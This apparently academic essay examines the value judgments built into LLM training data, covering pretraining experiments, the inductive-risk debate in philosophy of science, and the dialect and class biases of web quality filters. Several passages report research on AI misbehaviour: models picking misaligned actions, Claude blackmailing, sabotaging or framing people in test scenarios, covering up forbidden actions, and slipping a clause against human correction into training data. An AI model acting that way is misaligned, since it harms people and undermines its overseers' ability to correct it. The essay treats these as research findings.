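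Gabriel's paper shows how much this leaves undecided. Following instructions literally can go badly wrong. Researchers once trained a program to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. The developer should presumably train the model to follow what users intend instead, but users can intend harm. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into moving out. A model that writes it expresses no opinion about housing policy, but it helps the landlord against a tenant who isn't there to object. Users also can't supervise a fast system at every step, so the model needs some way to act when it has no instructions.

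A developer can't solve this by training the model on users' past choices either. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them and have preferences about how others should live. Citing the economist Amartya Sen, he adds that people who have had very little may have learned not to want more.

A model that follows users therefore needs limits. Gabriel considers basing them on John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Most limits of this kind are uncontroversial, and a model that follows users within them need not favour either side on compulsory voting. The reply therefore partly succeeds, because alignment presupposes some values but not a position on most political disputes. A company can't justify training its model to support compulsory voting by saying that it has to teach the model some values.

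The limits are contested in marginal cases. Gabriel asks whether the interests of animals and future generations should count. Suppose a farmer asks how to fit more hens into a shed. The model's training has given the hens no weight if it just helps, and some weight if it brings up their welfare unprompted. The developer can honestly say that they never meant to side with farmers against animal campaigners, which preserves neutrality of aim, but they can't claim neutrality of effect.

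The reply also assumes that a model trained to follow users within limits will do so, whatever else it has learned from its corpus.

### Whether ordinary text is harmless

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The first was trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly web pages. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, and they filled the gap by repeating other text. The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by language models. One model's extra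 documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of which they classed as misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

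| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

By this measure ordinary text did some harm, since the model did better without the text's discussion of AI. But a model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so 45% doesn't mean that the ordinary model had learned to be malicious. Overall it had only a slight tendency towards the actions its developers wanted, which is close to what the weak form predicts, though this average could hide strong tendencies in both directions on different questions.

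Post-training reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. Even with instructions to behave well in the system prompt, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

Post-training can also make a model look safer than it is. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests. After post-training that included examples of refusal, all the models complied with almost none. After a little more training on harmless mathematics problems, the model pretrained on ordinary text complied with 38.8%. A model that followed its users without any limits would comply with every harmful request, so even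 defenders of the follow-the-user reply need some of the training that this model lost.

The third experiment used a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put it in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. They concluded that this was mainly due to a gap in its safety training, rather than some part of post-training that encouraged it. The safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI behaves. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more often when the AI character had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation because post-training had taught good conduct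 to a character called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has retrained Sonnet 4 without the science fiction, and Tice and colleagues' filter removed much more than fiction. The 22% is also weak evidence about everyday use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the original blackmail exercise was meant to produce something "visceral enough to land" with policymakers. Comparisons between models on the same scenarios are still informative.

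None of these experiments used a completely unselected crawl. Tice and colleagues took their web text from a corpus tuned to raise test scores, and Maini and colleagues started from educational web pages, programming questions and mathematics. "Ordinary" here means that nobody chose the text for its moral content, which is roughly what neutrality of aim would permit. The experiments are evidence that training on such text can leave a model willing to help criminals or resist being shut down. They did not measure how it affects what a model says about minimum wages or compulsory voting.

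### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Developers who are uneasy about teaching values might prefer just to delete the worst text, which helped in the experiment by Tice and colleagues but backfired in the one by Maini and colleagues. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on text that a classifier had given the safest possible score, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, up from 38.8% without the filtering. They think the training data contained too little harmful material for the model to learn how to respond to it. Similarly, after post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues had trained on extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise.

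Adding good examples worked better. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. Training on the safest text and these rewritten pages lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding articles that teach moral lessons lowered it to 20%. Also marking harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining lowered it to about 8%. Introducing the tag only in post-training resulted in a rate of about 30%.

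Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when they included the reasons for it. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such examples, it fell to about 1%.

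A much smaller set of examples, only 3 million tokens, did equally well though it looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI behaving admirably reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

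Tice and colleagues found that teaching values made their models somewhat less accurate. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points, and the score on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% in the version that had the extra documents throughout training. Maini and colleagues found no comparable loss. A developer who accepts such a loss gives up some of an epistemic value for a non-epistemic one, and advocates of openly chosen values would say so in public.

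### How far the teaching carries

These results would matter less if the models had learned to behave well only in situations like the ones they were trained on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems by Claude and other AIs, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Publishing a constitution and training on it is therefore not enough to guarantee good conduct.

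The experiments contain signs of the same problem. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on temptations like those in the test, its score on the test improved but its behaviour in wider audits did not. This is worse than no improvement at all, because the test no longer reveals the fault. The model trained on ethical advice did better in a wider audit, but models trained on the constitution answered differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude believes or "what do you think". Tice and colleagues found that text about well-behaved AI helped even on questions without matching documents, but it did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

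*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. AI agents looked for ways to train away ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and training may carry over poorly when developers are instead trying to form a character that will behave well in situations nobody has thought of.

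The weak form of the argument still holds given this evidence, but it also applies in part to its own advocates. Developers who teach stated values still leave a good deal to chance, though less than those who use ordinary text. Users can learn from a published constitution what the developer intended, but they need other evidence to know whether the model behaves that way.

Text written to teach the stated values may also depart from them. Language models wrote most of the teaching material in all three experiments, including nearly 15 million documents for Tice and colleagues, far more than anyone could read. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help produce documents that would teach a model to accept correction by people even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing a model to decline to carry out changes it finds abhorrent. Lundqvist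 had not requested the clause and discovered it only after the experiment failed. One user's anecdote is weak evidence about how often this happens, but it describes a way for unintended values to get into carefully chosen data.

### Indoctrination at scale

The moral objection to choosing a model's values is strongest if the training works. A company can then press one contested morality on hundreds of millions of users, many of whom only want help with practical tasks, whereas a teacher who does this to a class of thirty has to answer to the parents, and the pupils have other teachers. Gabriel asks how alignment can avoid a situation in which some people simply impose their views on others. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) mention a long-standing concern that technology can "lock-in" values and relationships of authority. Language models might do this if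 text written with their help is used to train later models.

The technique also takes little compute. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, the resulting model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw good examples throughout pretraining. They acknowledge that bad actors could use any such method to teach their own values, and they consider which values to teach an important question but outside the scope of their work.

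Advocates of chosen values reply that unchosen data carries values too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the general point that people who create technologies shape the options open to everyone else. A developer who trains on whatever the web contains still does this, but nobody has to defend the result. Suppose a model's stories about engineers are all about men because most of the biographies in its corpus are. Critics have no decision to challenge, whereas they could quote a published principle that the model followed and demand a change.

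The reply is right about accountability, but it doesn't remove the objection. A slant that nobody chose is unlikely to serve the developer's interests consistently, while a company could choose values that suit its business or please a government. Being answerable for that choice doesn't give the company the right to make it. A company that openly trained its model to support compulsory voting would be easier to criticise than one whose crawled data happened to favour it. But its model would probably also be better at changing people's minds, since users can be swayed even by a slant they know about.

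Whether teaching values amounts to indoctrination therefore depends largely on which values a developer teaches. The case for teaching is strongest for values that almost nobody objects to and that are dangerous to leave to chance, such as not blackmailing people. It is weakest on contested questions, where the developer could train the model to set out both sides instead. Gabriel similarly thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines.

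## Can the value judgments be left to later stages or to users?

A developer may accept that somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, but doubt that an AI company has the right to decide it for everyone. One option is deferral, leaving the value judgment to a later stage of training or to the user. For example, the developer could keep a document in the corpus with a score attached, so that a historian can use it and a school can avoid it, whereas deleting the document would remove it for every purpose.

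Defenders of the value-free ideal proposed something similar for science in the 1950s, and philosophers still disagree about whether it works.

### Reporting a probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that scientists have to make value judgments if they accept or reject hypotheses. He concluded that they should not accept or reject them. In his main example, tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on who will receive the vaccine, because a mistake is much worse if the patients are children than if they are pet monkeys. If the probability is 99%, the same reasoning that gave a filter its threshold implies that using the vaccine is right as long as infecting a patient is less than 99 times as bad as leaving one unprotected. A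 vet who puts the ratio at 20 should use the vaccine, but a doctor who puts it at 1,000 should not.

A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore mislead one of them. Jeffrey pointed out that applying the doctor's standard to everybody gives the wrong answer for every less demanding use. He thought the scientist should either give both of them the probability or decide each case separately.

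A developer can follow this advice by keeping every document and attaching its score. In the invented corpus of a million documents, a school with a threshold of 0.1 would avoid 100,000 of them, while a moderation company with a threshold of 0.91 would use them all. To decide each case separately, the developer would have to build a corpus and pretrain a model for every customer, which few customers could afford.

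### Who accepts the probability

Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about it. If accepting any claim requires a value judgment, so does accepting this one, and the problem could repeat indefinitely. An engineer who doesn't want to accept that a document has a 0.3 probability of being harmful could report that this figure is 90% likely to be right, but would then have to accept the 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept claims about probabilities than any other claims, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

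MacGillivray argues in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* that the regress is not a problem, because we can include uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself. If the right score for a document is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, its probability of being harmful is 0.3, and an engineer can compare that with the threshold as usual.

This works for one document, but it leaves out how uncertain the total is for a large group. Among the 80,000 documents that score 0.3, the number of harmful ones will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 24,000 if the score is reliable and the documents are unrelated to each other. But if the classifier has misjudged the whole group in the same direction, the number could as easily be 16,000 as 32,000. The average is 24,000 in both cases, but a developer who can tolerate 24,000 harmful documents and not 32,000 needs to know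 which case applies. MacGillivray proposes that scientists also report their confidence, for example by stating how far they expect new data to change their estimates.

Without defending Jeffrey's view, Henschen argues that its critics have not refuted it, partly because the regress stops in practice. Researchers estimate the probability of a hypothesis, then check the assumptions behind that estimate, and soon have nothing further to estimate. Brown replies in *For Values in Science* that some uncertainty always remains, and that deciding whether it could do harm takes a value judgment. This reply seems weak for training data, because after two or three rounds of checking, further doubt about a score will rarely move a document across anyone's threshold.

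Brown's better objection is that different ways of estimating a probability give different results. Two competent teams could give the same post scores of 0.3 and 0.08. A school with a threshold of 0.1 would avoid the post if it used the first team's scores and keep it if it used the second's. Few schools will understand how each classifier works, so most can't sensibly choose between the teams.

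Building the classifier also involved value judgments before it produced any score. Somebody decided what counts as harmful, whom to ask for labels, and what to do when the labellers disagreed. Henschen argues that the uncertainty from such steps adds up, so scientists can pass on a single total. Brown answers that even if uncertainties add up, their consequences don't, because they can be of quite different kinds. For example, a labeller who mistakes a dialect word for an insult harms the dialect's speakers, but a school that uses the score is thinking about its pupils and can't tell from one number who bears which risk.

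Attaching scores therefore lets other people decide how much harm to tolerate, but not what counts as harm, unless the developer also supplies several sets of scores based on different definitions.

### Counting the same harm twice

There is a good reason to defer value judgments where possible. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that taking concern for society seriously counts against asking individual scientists to weigh the social consequences of their work. One problem is that the people who use the results will also weigh those consequences, so the same harm counts twice.

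The effect on a corpus could be large. Suppose a classifier team thinks that keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as losing an acceptable one, and trains the classifier with those costs. This multiplies the odds of harm by nine, so a document with a 0.02 probability of being harmful gets a score of about 0.16. A school that holds the same view excludes documents that score above 0.1, and so loses all million documents. Together, the team and the school have treated keeping a harmful document as 81 times as bad as losing an acceptable one, which neither of them believes. To apply its own values correctly, the school needs scores that nobody has already adjusted.

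In *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell (2024) gives a further reason to want Jeffrey's solution, arguing that letting values influence these decisions is in tension with principles of scientific ethics. Hatchwell thinks scientists can avoid this tension by using Bayesian models, which represent belief as a matter of degree. Such models suit a classifier that reports scores, but someone still has to choose what it scores.

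### Believing a claim and acting on it

Isaac Levi defended value-freedom differently in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960). Unlike Jeffrey, he thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but he distinguished accepting a hypothesis, or believing it, from acting on it. A doctor may believe that the vaccine is safe and still refuse to inject a child, because the evidence isn't strong enough for that purpose. On Levi's view, scientists who seek only the truth must choose how cautious to be, but they can do so without considering how a mistake would harm people outside science.

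According to *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, Levi's approach requires scientists to use the same fixed threshold for accepting a claim as true and for accepting it as false, so they cannot trade one kind of error for the other. The paper objects that this oversimplifies what scientists want, because endless truths interest nobody and researchers look for the ones that matter to their broader epistemic goals. This criticism is fair, but it does not by itself bring in moral or political values, since a goal such as explaining how cells divide is still epistemic.

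Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend value-freedom on related grounds. They accept that any scientific conclusion may be wrong, but deny that this forces anyone to appeal to social values. They say a significance threshold helps scientists decide whether their data show a real effect, but establishing that a theory is true takes confirmation by several methods. They also argue that adding social values would make matters worse, because scientists who disagree about evidence share the aim of truth and can hope to reach agreement, while there is no comparable way to settle disagreements about social values.

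Levi's distinction is of little help to someone running a filter, because deleting a document is an action. An engineer can believe that a post is probably harmless, since its score is only 0.3, and still delete it because wrongly keeping it would be serious. Lasting disagreement over values is a worry here too, but the engineer must still either keep the post or delete it.

The distinction is more useful for measurement. Someone counting the acceptable documents a filter has removed is trying to find out what is true, and shouldn't adjust the count because of what the developer might do with it. A trade union and an employers' association both need that count, even if they disagree about everything else.

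### Hedged claims

Scientists can also make weaker claims. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that they can avoid value-laden decisions by making uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. For example, a scientist who isn't sure that the sea will rise by half a metre can give a range so wide that nobody could reasonably doubt it, which leaves no serious risk of error to weigh. Betz thinks a range or a statement about what is possible may be enough, so not every claim needs a probability. His example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments.

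*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to translate its findings for its readers. The IPCC calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%, and somebody had to choose that number. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele likewise argues that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgments when they communicate results.

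Hedging also makes claims less informative. Brown, drawing on work by Kevin Elliott and Mathias Frisch, argues that scientists who hedge too much pass responsibility to people who know less than they do. A classifier team might say that the probability of the voting post being harmful is between 0.05 and 0.6. That is probably true, but a school with a threshold of 0.1 can't use it. A narrower range would be more useful but more likely to be wrong, and how narrow to make it depends on how much usefulness and accuracy each matter to the people who will rely on it.

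The best version of hedging is probably to state what each set of values implies. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses the example of earthquake warnings. Seismologists who see a 5% chance of an earthquake shouldn't announce that the town is safe. They can announce that people should leave if being caught in an earthquake would be more than 19 times as bad as leaving for nothing. The residents can then supply their own ratio. A data team could publish the same kind of statement about the invented corpus:

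| Probability of being harmful | Number of documents | Remove them if keeping a harmful one is worse than losing an acceptable one by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 80,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 49 |

Anyone with a view about the two mistakes can work out which documents to leave out. Henschen thinks that scientists who accept hypotheses at all should do so in this conditional way. Brown objects that even a conditional statement depends on uncertain estimates and on a decision about how much detail to give, so it doesn't restore the value-free ideal. But Brown accepts that it might be a good way to manage values, and most developers don't need it to do more than that.

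In *Inductive risk*, Dressel imagines a scientist who reasons without mistakes, and concludes that this scientist is never forced to make non-epistemic judgments in a way that undermines the value-free ideal, but sometimes ought to make them. For Dressel, the argument from inductive risk applies only if the evidence leaves a decision open, the scientist can't avoid deciding, and the decision could affect something of moral importance outside science. A developer who publishes a corpus with scores can avoid deciding which documents to leave out, but a developer who trains a model can't, because the model has to learn from some text and not from other text.

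### What a model does without a tag

Developers can put the scores into the training itself. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) describes an early method called conditional training. A classifier first scores each passage, for instance for toxicity. The developers then put one marker before passages that score well and another before those that score badly, and the model learns what kind of text follows each marker. They later prompt the finished model with the "good" marker. The models in the experiment were very small, but those trained this way produced much less toxic text than models trained normally, and lost little general ability.

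Conditional training keeps the bad text, as Jeffrey would want, but two markers carry less information than a score. The developer has to choose the threshold that separates them, and that choice changes what "good" means when a user asks for good text. In the invented corpus, a threshold of 0.5 puts the good marker on 980,000 documents, of which 42,000, or 4.3%, are harmful. A threshold of 0.1 puts it on 900,000 documents, of which 2% are harmful.

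The problem is harder when a user doesn't say what kind of text they want. If the model treats a missing marker as no information, it will write like the corpus as a whole, 6% of which is harmful regardless of the threshold the developers chose. That is three times the rate in text marked good under the stricter threshold. If every training passage had a marker, nobody can be sure what the model will do without one. The developers can avoid both outcomes by automatically adding the good marker to every conversation, but then they have made the decision that conditional training was supposed to leave open. Asking each user to choose would come closer to leaving the decision to users, though many would probably accept whichever option came first.

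Markers can also affect how the model uses the dialect, even though they remove no documents. With a threshold of 0.1, the 30,000 documents that a filter would have removed get the bad marker instead. The model can still read the dialect, which is better than deletion. But it learns to associate most of the dialect's writing with bad text, so it will rarely write in the dialect when a user asks for good text. Users could correct this only if the developers had also marked which documents were in the dialect.

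### What later training can undo

Developers more commonly train on whatever passes their basic filters and correct the model in post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) found evidence that this can work better than cleaning the data first. The researchers trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Adding toxic text made the models more toxic initially, but it also made toxicity easier to locate in their internal activity. The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting that activity as the models wrote. After steering, models that had seen a moderate amount of toxic text were less toxic than models trained on clean text, and the steering did less damage to their other abilities.

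This agrees with the experiments on teaching values. Maini and colleagues found that removing bad text backfired, and in Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding stories of bad AI seemed to help after post-training. These results are good news for developers who want to keep most of the web and make their value judgments later.

However, Korbak and colleagues found that models which learned the difference between good and bad text during pretraining did better than models that learned it only afterwards. Maini and colleagues found the same pattern with their warning tag. These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues if bad text is most useful to a model that learns early to recognize it as bad. In that case a developer can put off deleting text but should label it early, which requires someone to decide what counts as bad.

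Correcting a model later also assumes that nobody will undo the correction. Many developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biological topics before pretraining, then tried to teach the finished models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this much better than models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

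Deferring the judgment about dangerous knowledge creates a problem that doesn't arise with toxic language. If the developer of an open model leaves such knowledge in the corpus and trains the model to refuse requests for it, a determined user can remove the refusals and override the developer's decision. A developer who thinks the knowledge too dangerous to share has to filter it out before pretraining, even though that also denies it to legitimate researchers.

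Removing material before training may not remove the related ability. Suppose a developer takes material about cyberattacks out of the training data to limit misuse, but the new model still does better on a hacking test than the developer's previous one. The developer has given up some ability that security staff could have used to test their own systems, and has still released a model that is better at hacking than the last. This could happen if breaking into computers depends largely on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove, whereas the biological knowledge in the study by O'Brien and colleagues may depend more on particular facts.

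A developer who removes such material applies one standard to all users, much as Jeffrey's scientist would by holding the vet to the doctor's standard. Jeffrey objects that the vet would then lose a useful vaccine for no good reason. The objection is weaker here, because the vet can't use the vaccine to infect the doctor's patients, but a person who receives a model's weights can use them to attack other people's computers.

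### What users can decide

Leaving a judgment to post-training usually means the same company makes it a few months later. A company that trains its model on a written constitution, for example, has postponed some of its choices without handing them to anyone else. But according to the arguments about autonomy and mandate, users should make the choices themselves.

According to Dressel, a scientist's values wrongly restrict other people's decisions when the restriction rules out options those people might want, they have not consented to it, and it results from the scientist's non-epistemic values. A developer who deletes every page that supports compulsory voting, because they dislike the policy, meets all three conditions. A developer who keeps the pages and offers a setting for how strongly the model argues does not meet all three, because users can change the setting.

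Many choices can be left to users, such as whether the model swears, whether the villain of their novel is a racist, and whether an essay on minimum wages argues one side or presents both. If they choose badly, they get an answer they don't like and can ask again. The developer has to keep enough text of each kind in the training data for every setting to work, and this is hard for rare opinions and small languages. Users must also know that each setting exists and understand what it does.

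User settings work badly when a mistake would harm someone other than the user. A user looking for a private citizen's telephone number has little reason to worry about the person who will get the calls, and a landlord who wants to frighten a tenant would choose whichever setting produced a threatening letter. We can't expect either of them to weigh the two errors fairly. Someone else has to set limits for them, and a developer who publishes a model's weights may have to set some of those limits in the training data.

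The developer also has to make the choices that every setting depends on. Users cannot restore a website that the crawler never visited or ask for less of something that no classifier has scored. If a user who has never opened the settings asks whether voting should be compulsory, the model will answer according to its defaults, whether or not the developer chose them deliberately.

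## What filters remove and whose writing is lost

Users cannot restore a page that a filter removed before training. The argument from inductive risk shows that somebody has to judge how bad each kind of filtering mistake is. Developers could fairly ignore that argument if every sensible judgment led to much the same model, but only experiments can settle whether the models would be similar.

Researchers can count the pages that a filter removes, compare models trained on differently filtered text, or study what happens to the people who use those models. Most of the evidence is about removed pages, and very little is about people. A result from one of these methods doesn't establish what the others would find. For example, a filter could remove 60% of a dialect's pages, as in the invented corpus, and the remaining 40% might still be enough for a model to learn the dialect.

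### A list of forbidden words

C4 is a corpus of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its model T5. Its makers deleted every page containing any word on a public list of obscenities, which includes "sex" and was first created to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that the list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages. That is 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

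Dodge's team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by subject, and only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

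Dodge and colleagues used a classifier that guesses a text's dialect to find out whose English the list removed. Other researchers had trained the classifier on tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of the pages that the classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled white-aligned English.

These rates are inexact. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same classifier to C4 and asked three native speakers of African American Language, all trained in linguistics, to read some of the pages it had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the classifier was barely confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore a rate for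 pages that a faulty classifier labels African American, and the rate for real speakers could be higher or lower. The direction of the effect is more certain, because a different program, which looks for grammatical features such as "he be driving", found fewer of every feature in C4 after the word list was applied.

Some developers accept such losses on purpose. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking whole websites if too many of their pages contained banned expressions. The developers wanted to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models, so they gave catching bad sites priority over sparing good ones, and blocked many harmless sites as a result. They explicitly made the judgment about two kinds of mistake that Rudner described.

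### Filters that look for quality

Many developers now rely on classifiers that score a page's quality. OpenAI used an influential early one to filter the training data for GPT-3, released in 2020. It trained the classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and articles shared on Reddit from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a replica and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Each score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an article is high quality.

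Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated places scored higher. Each factor had a small effect with the others held constant, but the effects add up. Suppose one school has 2,000 pupils and is in a wholly urban county, in a district where a typical house costs $800,000 and 65% of adults have degrees. Another has 250 pupils and is in a wholly rural county, in a district where those figures are $100,000 and 15%. The researchers' formula predicts that the first school's average score would be about 15 percentage points higher. But these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject could matter more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

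Gururangan's team found that the filter mostly did not track quality in other senses, which weakens the possible defense that richer schools may simply produce better newspapers. News outlets with a poor record for accuracy scored as well as reliable ones. For essays from an English language exam, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored worse than amateur fan fiction. These results are evidence that the filter did not select pages for accuracy, which would have been an epistemic reason for keeping them.

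Gururangan and colleagues measured the filter's scores but did not test their effects by training a language model on the filtered text. OpenAI also used some randomness when selecting pages by score, so a low-scoring article could still be included.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters from earlier projects on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. With a filter like GPT-3's, discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of pages removed 33% of those from self-described home inspectors, while keeping only the top 10% retained 38% of those from news correspondents. Filters of this kind partly select for subject, and what people write about depends on their work.

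Some results did not fit the expectation that filters favour the powerful. Almost every filter removed more of organisations' pages than of individuals', although the researchers had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors. They found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations did score lower, but the relationship was weak.

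Filters for English had a clearer geographical effect. One removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. It misclassified some names of people and products as foreign words, and it removed some pages because they repeated their text in a second language. The post on compulsory voting could be removed for its Spanish passages. English filters also remove more than quality filters do. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports discarding about half of all documents for not being English, and then 24% of the rest for poor quality.

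Removing a page from a training corpus does not always harm its author. Lucy and colleagues note that some people would rather not have their writing included.

### Whether current classifiers are different

Several recent corpora use a classifier to select pages for educational value. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open corpus, its makers had Meta's Llama 3 model rate sample pages from 0 to 5 and trained a much smaller classifier to predict the ratings. They then kept the pages from the larger FineWeb corpus that the classifier scored at least 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of them, and that a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion, about four times as many.

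The newer classifiers still reward a particular way of writing. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and roughly 6% or 7% of the pages went from failing to passing. Two classifiers from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus reacted more strongly on average. A clearer layout may make a page easier to learn from, so some of the increase could be deserved. But a mechanic's first-person explanation of brakes, with jokes, is less likely to get into the corpus than the same facts written like an encyclopaedia entry.

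Part of the problem is the model that supplied the ratings. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages using the same instructions, the students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The gap is probably larger than it would be for typical pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

The finding about dialect also still broadly holds. Deas and colleagues ran 16 recent filters on web pages in African American Language and in the mainstream English of white Americans, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American pages. Two of the three exceptions were trained on examples that included Wikipedia, which suggests that a preference for Wikipedia doesn't always work against dialects. The team also searched 12 open corpora for pages in the dialect. Such pages made up about 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009%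 of FineWeb-Edu, a thirtyfold drop. The share would have stayed the same if the educational filter had removed these pages at the same rate as others. The dialect classifier is often wrong, so some of the lost pages were probably mislabeled lists of song titles.

In DCLM-Baseline, another widely used open corpus, the share was about 0.01%. The count was done too early to include Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The makers of Dolma 3 ranked quality within topics, so a home inspector's page is no longer ranked against a news correspondent's. But a page can still rank low within its topic because of its style.

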